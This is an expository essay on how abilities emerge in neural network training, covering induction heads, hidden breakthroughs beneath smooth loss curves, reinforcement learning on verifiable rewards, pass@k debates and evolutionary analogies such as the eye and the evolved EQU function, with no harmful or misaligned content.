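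In this formula, longer passages reduce the number of steps, but in Muşat's analysis a longer context lengthens the wait. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict between their results and another study's. They argue that longer passages of real text supply more tokens per step and more repeated phrases, and that this outweighs the greater difficulty of finding the right token among many.

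The repetition also has to be reliable for induction heads to form. In artificial text based on real word pairs, the researchers varied how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it when it did. When the same token followed only a tenth of the time, no induction heads formed, however often the first token recurred.

These results make the timing of a sudden change predictable, which most of the progress measures for grokking did not. But the researchers already knew which circuit to look for and had many runs in which it formed. They could not have fitted a formula like this to an ability that no model had yet acquired.

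*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples most strengthened induction heads and found them spread evenly over the training run, even though the heads' scores jumped in a short window. The heads kept developing when the researchers hid 95% of the training examples in that window. These results fit a build-up that began long before the jump, and make it unlikely that a batch of special examples triggered the jump. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) cites an experiment in a language model with 3 million parameters, where giving some tokens more weight in training could make induction heads form sooner, later or not at all.

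The jump also appears in measures that don't score answers as simply right or wrong. Aoyama and colleagues tracked how much attention the heads gave to the correct token and how highly the model ranked that token among all possible tokens. Both changed abruptly at about the same time, and accuracy followed slightly later.

### From induction heads to general reasoning

A general reasoning procedure would presumably have far more parts than an induction circuit. If all of them were weak at first and useless alone, the plateau could outlast the training run, as the product example suggests. If the plateau ended during the run, the ability could appear within a small fraction of it, as in-context learning did.

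The number of parts matters less if they don't all have to develop together from weak beginnings. In Muşat's analysis, copying gets a useful gradient immediately, and attention to the previous token forms quickly once the other two parts exist. Many components are also useful on their own when a model trains on ordinary text rather than random tokens. The parts of a reasoning procedure could then form at different times and for different reasons, leaving only a few connections to make at the end.

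In that case, the final step might have no plateau before it, as in the clamping experiments when only one subcircuit was left to learn. Someone examining the model could find the parts well in advance, but each would look like a component doing an ordinary job. The combined ability could therefore be close even if no plateau had appeared.

Some evidence from language models suggests that later circuits build on earlier ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which help a model work out a task from a few examples in the prompt, appeared around step 16,000, and the paper argues that they develop from induction heads.

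The average strength of the second kind of head rose gradually until the end of training, and so did the models' accuracy at learning from examples in the prompt. Individual heads could still have changed quickly, because the results are averages over many heads at only eight checkpoints. But even though the models had a working component to build on for most of the run, the more complex ability took most of the run to develop.

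## Language-model training: fast changes under a smooth loss curve

A language model's aggregate loss is an average over every kind of token in the text. If the model learns each skill quickly but at a different time, the loss curve can still look smooth throughout.

Neel Nanda saw this on a task with only a few skills. He trained a small transformer to add five-digit numbers, using new examples throughout training. The loss was averaged over the six digits of the answer, counting a possible leading zero. Each digit went through its own phase change, so the overall curve fell in a series of small bumps. The order varied between runs, although the model tended to learn the first two digits early. Fifteen-digit addition produced 16 phase changes.

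The bumps shrink as the number of skills grows. A network that guesses at random among the ten possible values of a digit has a loss of about 2.3 on that digit. Learning to predict one digit perfectly therefore lowers the average loss by 0.38 over six digits and by 0.14 over 16. With a thousand equally common skills, the same improvement in one skill would lower the average by 0.002, too little to notice on an ordinary plot.

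The drops also have to come at different times. In another of Nanda's tasks, the network read a list with exactly one two-digit number and had to repeat that number at the end. It learned a separate rule for each of ten possible numbers, and each rule had its own phase change. But the rules were equally hard, so the changes nearly coincided and the overall curve was less bumpy than the one for addition.

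Nanda conjectured that most of what a large model does comes from many separate circuits, each of which forms in a phase change. On this view, each phase change causes a small drop in loss, and the smooth loss curve is the sum of these drops. He called this speculation and noted that a broad ability might depend on many circuits and so still develop gradually.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the smoothing in a setting where they knew every skill in advance. They trained a network on 64 tasks, each of which was to compute the parity of two bits, and some tasks appeared much more often than others. The loss on each task fell sharply at its own time. The fall in the weighted average of all 64 was 22.6 times broader than the fall on the median task.

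The aggregate loss can hide a large improvement in a skill even when the skill is needed more often than the one token in ten thousand in the earlier example. Suppose that 1% of tokens need some skill, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The probability the model gives the right token then rises from about 5% to about 37%, but the aggregate loss falls by only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, for example from 2.5 to 2.48.

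### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this picture into a theory of how language models improve. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, each of which a model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most frequently useful pieces first. In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one skill. The kth most frequent skill matters for a share of tokens equal to

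share = k^−(1 + α) ÷ Z

where α is a small positive number and Z makes the shares add up to 1. Once a model has learned n skills, the loss it could still remove comes from tokens that need a skill it lacks. The shares of those missing skills add up to a total roughly proportional to n^−α. The loss therefore follows a smooth curve as n grows, even though the model gains every skill in a single jump. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, the loss falls in the same way as models get larger, and researchers do observe curves of this shape.

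The theory worked well on artificial data. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 parity tasks that appeared with different frequencies and each depended on three bits out of 100. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

They also examined seven Pythia language models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights. Across the first six, the average loss was proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.083. If α is 0.083, the most frequent skill matters for about 8% of tokens, the seventh for about 1% and the thousandth for about one token in 22,000. The skill in the 1% example would then be among the first a model learns, and most of what it learned later would lower the average loss far less. With the same exponent, a model must be about 10% larger to lower the loss from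 2.5 to 2.48.

The losses on individual tokens supported the theory less clearly. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens draw on several skills, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. The drops were also between models of different sizes, not within one training run.

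They then tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose gradients pointed in similar directions, on the assumption that such tokens use the same parts of the network. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of places where the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank roughly as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more, so this is a weak test of the theory.

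*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on the theory to derive a formula for how model size and the amount of distinct training text jointly limit performance. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which also assumes discrete skills, reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps.

Frequency is also unlikely to determine the order alone. Minniti and colleagues derive an approximate rule in which the time a network needs to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty divided by its frequency. The difficulty depends on what the network can already do. For example, x⁸ is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can square numbers, because it only has to square three times.

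They tested the rule on pairs of tasks in which the harder task could build on the simpler one. When the harder task came up 1.1 times as often as the simpler one, the network learned the simpler one first. When it came up five times as often, the network usually learned the harder one first, apparently by a direct shortcut. So the mixture of training data can determine whether a network builds on an earlier skill.

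This matters for general reasoning because a widely useful but very hard skill could be learned late, which could not happen if frequency alone set the order of learning. However, Minniti and colleagues have not tested their rule on natural language, and they say it is unclear how far the idea of sudden acquisition applies to complex skills.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

If most tokens depend on several skills, even the loss on a single token is a kind of average. In one of the composed tasks from the same experiments, for example, the answer was 0 only if two hidden bits were both 1. Once the network could compute one of the bits, it could predict the answer with certainty whenever that bit was 0, which was half the time. Its loss therefore fell to half a bit and stayed there until the network learned to compute the other. If a token depended on dozens of skills instead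 of two, the steps would blur together.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a way to separate such steps by splitting the loss twice, first by token and then by the direction in which the weights moved.

1. They record the loss on each test token at short intervals during training.
2. They choose a set of directions in weight space. At regular points in training, they add the direction along which the loss curves most sharply, and they keep each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones.
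3. Between one checkpoint and the next, they credit each direction with part of the change in a token's loss. The credit is the token's slope along that direction times the distance that the weights moved along it, plus a correction for curvature.
4. They add up the credits over time, which gives one curve for each token and direction. For each direction, they then group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

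Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −2 along one direction and +1 along another, and the weights move by 0.01 along both. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.02 and the second raises it by 0.01. The token's ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.01.

To find when a curve f changes most abruptly, they look for the time t that gives the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

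This is the change over the next Δ steps minus the change over the previous Δ steps. A group of tokens has a hidden breakthrough if this time, averaged over the group, comes after the ordinary loss has flattened.

The definition is easy to meet, because every curve has a sharpest bend and the definition does not require that bend to be large. For a falling curve, the formula as printed also marks the end of the drop rather than the start, so a drop that began before the plateau could count as hidden.

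Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a three-layer transformer with about 9 million weights, which learned to add three-digit numbers. They wanted to see whether the groups would match two kinds of skill: handling a particular digit of the answer, and carrying, as in 247 + 185, where 7 + 5 makes 12 and the 1 moves to the next column.

| | Ordinary loss curves | Curves split by direction |
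|---|---|---|
| Groups that match digit positions | Yes | Yes |
| Highest share of carries in any group | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Share of groups with a hidden breakthrough | 0% | 35.5% |

Random digits produce a carry a little less than half the time, so the ordinary curves hardly separated carrying from not carrying. In the best group, the split curves separated the two almost perfectly, and that group contained about three quarters of the relevant carries.

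The 0.97 is the best result from many groups, so it is probably biased upward. With random directions, the best group still reached 0.90, which suggests that splitting the loss matters more for finding the carries than the choice of directions does. The choice matters much more for finding hidden breakthroughs, since only 3.1% of the groups had one when the directions were random. This low rate is some evidence that the generous definition does not simply pick up noise.

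They then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens that a simple grammatical label could describe. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital". Along the same direction, the curve for these phrases moved the opposite way from the curve for similar phrases in lists. Several groups changed abruptly along their direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

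This is good evidence that a smooth curve can contain sharp changes, but a sharp change along one direction need not be a sudden new ability. If the full loss on a group of tokens falls smoothly, the model's predictions on those tokens are improving smoothly on average, whatever happens along each direction. The split shows that the improvement has separate parts, but not that someone using the model would notice a jump.

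The method is also more likely to find narrow skills. The automatic labels describe only the parts of speech of a token and the three tokens before it, so they could not identify a group of tokens that depended on a skill such as following an argument. Kangaslahti and colleagues say that the groups they could not label may contain other skills. They have tried the method only on small models, because it needs very frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation.

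Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for changes in what a model writes. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated this from five random starts. The average length of the real words in its output rose from about 1.5 letters to about 2.5 along an S-shaped curve, and the number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply. For the word "you", the model at first mostly produced "y", then briefly "yo", then the full word. The loss curves showed no matching change.

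The result is modest because the fastest growth in the model's stock of real words took a quarter of the training, from about step 250 to step 400 of a 600-step run. A word also counts as correct only if every letter is right, and this kind of scoring can make steady progress look abrupt.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

Some fast changes do show in the aggregate loss. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words missing from a text. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, if "nests" is missing from a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". The researchers call this specialisation syntactic attention structure, and measured it by how well the attention links grammatically related words.

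Researchers trained BERT from three random starts. Each time, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this fall. During the second part of the fall, the model began to do much better on BLiMP, which tests whether it prefers the grammatical sentence in each of many pairs. Both changes were still abrupt when they used continuous measures instead of accuracy.

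Syntactic attention meets the requirement that intermediate steps be useful, because the loss fell as this attention pattern formed, before the model did well on the grammar test. But the pattern is a component the model can use to judge grammar, not a weak form of that ability.

To find out whether the later ability depended on it, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, they compared the models:

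| Syntactic attention | Loss on missing words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppression throughout training removed the sudden improvement in grammar and left the model worse at the end, which is stronger evidence of dependence than the order of events alone. But the model's accuracy was still 0.67, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it found other ways to handle some of the grammar.

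Briefly suppressing syntactic attention made the model slightly better, though this advantage faded with longer training. The improvement probably came about because syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy. When the researchers suppressed syntactic attention, the loss dropped sharply earlier, at around step 6,000, possibly because the model was learning the other strategy instead. If they stopped the suppression soon enough, syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. If they waited until well after the other strategy was established, syntactic attention did not rise suddenly at all.

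An early useful stage can therefore prevent a later one. In this case, the course of training determined whether a whole internal structure formed. If a general reasoning procedure competed with shallower strategies in the same way, a useful path to it might exist at the start of training but disappear later.

### Would general reasoning show in the curve?

These studies undermine one argument for gradual acquisition. A smooth loss curve doesn't prove that a model gained all its abilities slowly, because the curve would look much the same if the model had gained many of them quickly.

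A sudden gain in general reasoning should still be visible in the loss curve. The hidden changes that researchers have found are narrow, such as carrying a digit or recognising one kind of noun phrase. General reasoning, by definition, helps in many domains, so if it arrived quickly, it should lower the loss on many kinds of token at once, and the drops would add up. If it lowered the loss from 3 to 1 on 20% of tokens, the aggregate loss would fall by 0.4, which would be easy to see. Syntactic attention, which helps with most sentences, and induction heads, which are useful in almost any text, each briefly steepened the curve.

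This visibility objection is serious, but the 20% is its weak point, because ordinary text may rarely need general reasoning. Most words follow from grammar, common phrases or facts, and a writer who has reasoned something out usually states the steps, so a model can often predict the conclusion from the text just before it. Nobody has measured what share of tokens a general reasoning procedure would help to predict. Michaud and colleagues found that losses close to zero were by far the most common in the Pythia models, which leaves almost nothing to gain on those tokens. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits. Reasoning might help with some of these, but others, such as the name of a new character, may be unpredictable however well a model reasons.

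The procedure might also help with many tokens but only a little with each, because by the time it formed, a large model would already have shallow circuits that predicted most of those tokens fairly well. If the procedure lowered the loss on 20% of tokens by 0.1 each, the aggregate loss would fall by 0.02, the same as in the 1% example. In modular addition, the general algorithm replaced memorised answers while the training loss stayed flat. A general procedure that replaced shallow circuits in a language model could have a similarly small effect on the loss, even if it solved new problems that the shallow circuits could not.

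A third possibility is that the procedure forms quickly, but the model starts using it in one domain after another, as other circuits connect to it. The loss curve would then stay smooth, but the model's abilities would also grow smoothly. This helps explain how a circuit could go unnoticed, but it gives little support to a sudden jump in ability.

The objection is therefore strongest for a procedure that greatly improves the prediction of ordinary text. Such a procedure would probably cause a visible drop in the loss, and the model would probably learn it early if it was not too hard. The objection is much weaker for a procedure that seldom helps predict ordinary text. Even a visible drop would give no warning, since it appears only as the change happens and does not identify the new ability.

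How much a change shows in the average loss also depends on the share of the training data it affects. If the loss on tokens that need reasoning drops from 3 to 1, the average falls by 0.02 when those tokens make up 1% of the data, and by 1 when they make up half.

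## Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

Developers first train current language models to predict ordinary text, which is called pretraining. They then train them on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. Nearly every example here calls for reasoning, so a fast gain would show clearly in the training curve. But the training signal is much less informative than in pretraining, which makes it harder to meet the requirement that each intermediate step be useful.

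### Learning from right and wrong answers

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In a common version called GRPO, each round works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. It draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
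3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the spread of the rewards.
4. It changes the weights to make attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.

Suppose 2 of 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.125, so before the division each right attempt gets +0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125, whether it went wrong only in its last line or was nonsense throughout. If all 16 are wrong, the average is zero, so every attempt gets zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

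If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% |

In pretraining, raising the probability of the right token from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the loss on that token by 2.3 every time it occurs. In reinforcement learning, the same improvement in a success rate usually goes undetected, because every attempt still fails in more than 98% of groups.

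Also, when successes are rare, the average training update is small, however many attempts the model makes. In a simple case, one adjustable score sets the probability of success, p. Under gradient descent, p then grows at the rate p(1 − p)² if the model is trained to predict a worked solution, as in pretraining, and at the rate p²(1 − p)² if it is trained to raise the success rate itself.

| What the model learns from | Time for p to go from 0.01% to 1% | Further time to reach 90% |
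|---|---|---|
| A worked solution | 4.6 | 16 |
| A reward for success | 9,900 | 120 |

When a model learns from rewards, about 99% of the training time passes before its success rate, p, reaches 1%. While p is small, it grows at a rate proportional to its square, as each of the three weak parts did in the product example. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which makes early growth about four times faster with groups of 16, but p still takes a long time to reach 1%.

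Some methods give every wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of its group, so a group in which every attempt fails still changes the weights. The change makes those attempts less likely but gives no information about which other attempts would be right. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model with 7 billion weights this way, using only problems it had just failed in all eight attempts. On two difficult benchmarks, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the original did. However, the model may already have been able to solve many of the training problems occasionally, since a model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row about two thirds of the time.

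### A long wait and an abrupt rise

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of training could teach a model to solve problems that it previously could not solve at all. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for it, so pretraining could not have included solutions in that form. One kind of instruction removes the colour at the front of the tape and uses it to choose the next instruction, and the other adds a colour to the end.

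The researchers wrote 14 families of problems and concentrated on one called HAS, in which the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. Even at a success rate of 1 in 4,000, only about one step in five would include a success.

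Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model only for programs that passed every test, and it did not improve. They then gave partial credit, equal to the share of tests that a program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but almost no program passed every test. After they switched back to the strict reward, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, or more than a day of computing. The share then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model could solve the whole test set.

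Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but unlike the networks in the modular addition experiments, the model was still failing on its training problems before the jump. A success rate that grows at a rate proportional to its own square would produce a curve of this shape. All-or-nothing scoring may also exaggerate the jump.

Training on other families first could replace partial credit. The model trained on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. It mastered HAS after practising recognising patterns in the tape, but made little progress after practising reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. An intermediate stage therefore has to share something with the final task, not just be easier.

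Other aids only brought the jump forward. Reusing successful programs in later training made the rise slower once it began, and showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue from there made training less stable.

On a harder family of tasks called PREPEND, even giving partial credit did not work. The partial score rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. A long plateau can therefore mean that a jump is coming or that the model will never learn the task.

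The researchers saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-weight model on HAS and with the smaller model on other tasks. In one of those tasks, the model had to write programs that calculate where a bouncing ball will be at a given time. It could already solve some of these problems, so it needed no partial credit. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. They used this task to test how far the new skill would transfer:

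| Test problems | Success after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the training difficulty | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | Below 10% |
| Unseen combinations, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that give perfectly repeating motion | Near zero |

The results for combinations are impressive because the original model almost never solved those problems. Sun and colleagues suggest that combinations are easier in code, since a program can often combine two features by merging their modules. The model's skill did not transfer to problems that needed a different kind of solution. A general reasoning procedure would have to work on such problems too, so this jump is weak evidence about how such a procedure would develop.

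### Easier problems as stages

Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, and the easy ones can supply the stages that hard ones lack. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse how this works in a simplified transformer. Each problem gives a starting state and a list of L instructions to apply in order. The model can already carry out any single instruction, but it must learn to attend to the right one at each step. It gets a reward only if the final state is correct.

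Let Δ be the probability that the model gives to the right next state, minus the probability it gives to an unrelated one. Apart from lucky guesses, the success rate is then about Δᴸ, and the training signal from problems of length L is proportional to

Δᴸ × (1 − Δ)

The first factor is tiny when the model is unreliable and the problem is long. If Δ is 0.5, the factor is about 0.03 for five steps and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 45 steps. The second factor is tiny when the model rarely makes mistakes, because little remains to correct.

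A plateau occurs when the model solves nearly all short problems but still fails long ones. Suppose its attention gives the right instruction 55 times as much weight as each of the others. The right instruction gets 93% of the attention in a list of five, 53% in a list of 50 and 10% in a list of 500. The model may be close to perfect at five steps but fail almost every time at 500, so neither length gives much signal. The few remaining errors on short problems keep slowly strengthening the attention to the right instruction, which is hidden progress towards solving the long ones. Eventually the model begins to solve long problems, and these produce a strong signal.

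Huang and colleagues prove how long this takes when each length is R times the one before. Let d be the number of possible states, and let C be a constant that describes how strongly the model's existing knowledge favours the right next state. If R is very large, the plateau before the next length lasts for a time proportional to about d^(C − 1), while the rise that follows takes a time at most proportional to the length itself. If R is moderate, the plateau is shorter by a factor of at least about

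d^(C² ÷ (C + R))

With d = 60 and C = 4, this factor is about 55,000 when each length is double the last, but only 60 when each is 12 times the last. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, and the theorems concern very large d, so the figures only illustrate how much the size of the gaps matters. With small gaps, the model starts to succeed at the next length while the current one still provides a useful signal. The researchers call this an implicit curriculum, because the problems become learnable in order of difficulty without anyone scheduling them. Earlier theorems on composition show a similar benefit from mixing short and long chains when training supplies the right answers.

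They also trained real language models to multiply numbers. A model with 1.5 billion weights soon exceeded 90% accuracy when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. With only five-digit numbers, it never got one right in 1,000 steps. In mixtures with small gaps, such as every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths one after another. In mixtures with large gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the next length improved only after a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero throughout.

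The multiplication results support the claim that large gaps delay learning, but the jump that the theory predicts never occurred on the longest problems. The theory also assumes that problems differ only in their number of steps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may need rarer skills as well as more steps, and that their analysis does not cover planning or search.

### New procedures or better use of old ones

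Researchers disagree about whether this training creates reasoning procedures or makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is about 99%. If training raises the success rate to 80% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 40% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

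Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts before this training than after it. On a set of competition problems, the original model could solve nearly all of those that the trained model could.

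Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues checked the written reasoning on some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems on a school mathematics benchmark, the original model had produced at least one correct argument. They concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds, but did not rule out that larger-scale reinforcement learning could eventually go further. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger model raised its score however many attempts it was allowed.

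The results on HAS show that training can make a model solve problems it previously failed to solve in a realistic number of attempts. However, that training used partial credit and carefully matched practice, while Yue and colleagues studied more standard training.

Chen and colleagues argue that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. In their experiments, standard training made some problems solvable that the original model had failed 256 times, but it made more problems unsolvable. They attribute the decline to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts is almost certain to succeed within 256, so more training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can reduce the variety of the model's answers. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through their training set, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3%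 to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Failing a problem 256 times doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability to solve it, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would still fail all 256 times 77% of the time. In principle, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so whether an ability is "already there" depends on how many attempts are allowed.

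Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) took a more informative approach in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, testing which of the trained model's choices matter. On 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, training raised the success rate of a model with 4 billion weights from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens and raised the success rate to 18.4%, which is about nine tenths of the gain from training.

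Making the original model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, was enough alone to raise its success rate to 13.2%. But later choices mattered more, and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their benefit. A sampling method that favours answers to which the original model already assigns a high probability did not reproduce it either, although it helped on easier problems.

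The original model could evidently carry out most of the reasoning once something else had made a few decisions for it, which supports the view that the parts came from pretraining. However, those decisions were not simply the original model's most likely choices, so training did more than make those choices more likely.

Measurements inside the networks give mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning builds new reasoning mechanisms. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with 1 billion weights through 13 checkpoints. Errors planted in arithmetic could be detected from its internal activity about equally well throughout. But the model's success rate rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may have been little change to find. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features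 related to reasoning that were inactive in the first few checkpoints and active by the end. It interprets them as newly built, though a new feature can combine components that already existed.

The two sides may partly be describing the same change at different scales. Suppose a solution depends on ten decisions, and a model makes each one correctly 30% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail all 256 attempts in a test. If training raises each decision to 90%, the model succeeds about 35% of the time. The model could already make each decision correctly before training, but it almost never made all ten correctly in the same attempt.

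### Consequences for a sudden jump

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what pretraining built, the useful intermediate stages occurred during pretraining. Each skill could have formed because it helped to predict text, without any reward for solving whole problems. A short period of reinforcement learning could then make the right combination of skills common. The model that Zhang and colleagues studied nearly doubled its success rate on the competition problems within 460 training steps. Someone who compared only the finished models would see a jump, even though most of the preparation had happened earlier.

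Developers could get some warning by giving the pretrained model many attempts at hard problems. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. However, this test would miss the ten-decision example, and it only works on problems whose answers someone can check.

If reinforcement learning does build new procedures, it still needs stages, which must come from partial credit or easier problems. Developers often choose the stages but, as with HAS and PREPEND, they may not know in advance whether those stages will lead to the final task.

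## Natural selection as a test of the argument

Natural selection imposes a version of the incremental-usefulness requirement, because it cannot preserve a partly formed organ just because the complete organ will be useful later. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin accepted that his theory would break down if any complex organ could not have formed through numerous slight modifications.

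Darwin expected organs to pass through many intermediate states and sometimes to change function on the way, as Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) recount in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. On this view, a part could spread because it was useful for one job and later become part of an organ that does another.

Evolution is a good test of the argument about neural networks because it also works through small changes without foresight, and it produced human reasoning.

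### The eye as the gradual case

Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated how long an eye would take to form if every small change had to improve it. Their model starts with a patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a dark layer, and ends with an eye with a lens. At each stage, some length, width or protein density changes slightly, and the image becomes a little sharper.

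"A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve" assumes a change of only 0.005% per generation and estimates that an eye would evolve in about 364,000 generations. Because the changes compound, the total is equivalent to about 1,830 successive changes of 1%. For an animal that breeds once a year, the process would take a few hundred thousand years.

The eye strongly supports the case for gradual acquisition because it has many intermediate stages, each a weaker version of the finished eye. Even so, the estimated 364,000 years needed for an eye to evolve is less than 0.1% of the time animals have existed, so the change is quick on that timescale.

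The estimate is a calculation rather than a record of any real eye, and *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that people sometimes wrongly call it a simulation. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* reports preliminary analyses that support the result, but notes that the model covers only the shape of an isolated eye and leaves out the nerves needed to use it.

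### Programs that evolved a complex function

Biologists cannot trace every stage in the evolution of a real organ, because most intermediate forms are extinct. Lenski and colleagues avoided this problem by studying computer programs that copy themselves with random errors. Each population held 3,600 programs, which competed for the energy they needed to run their instructions. A program with more energy copied itself faster.

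The first program had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Its descendants could gain energy by reading 32-bit strings and producing the correct output of a logic function. The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so programs had to build every other function out of it. Harder functions brought more energy.

| Function | Fewest NAND operations needed | Energy multiplied by |
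|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 at each position where they match. A program earned no reward for EQU if even one bit was wrong. The rewards for different functions multiplied, so a program that could do both NOT and AND got eight times the basic energy.

The researchers then changed which functions earned energy:

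| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations that could get energy only from EQU failed even though they tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million different ones each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions provided energy. Without rewards for the simpler functions, selection had nothing to preserve on the way to EQU. Networks trained only on long chains of steps failed for a similar reason.

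None of the eight simpler functions was essential, though, since each was missing from at least one of the 23 programs whose immediate offspring first performed EQU. Those parent programs could perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, typically seven. An observer who knew that EQU needed useful stages still could not have predicted which ones a population would use.

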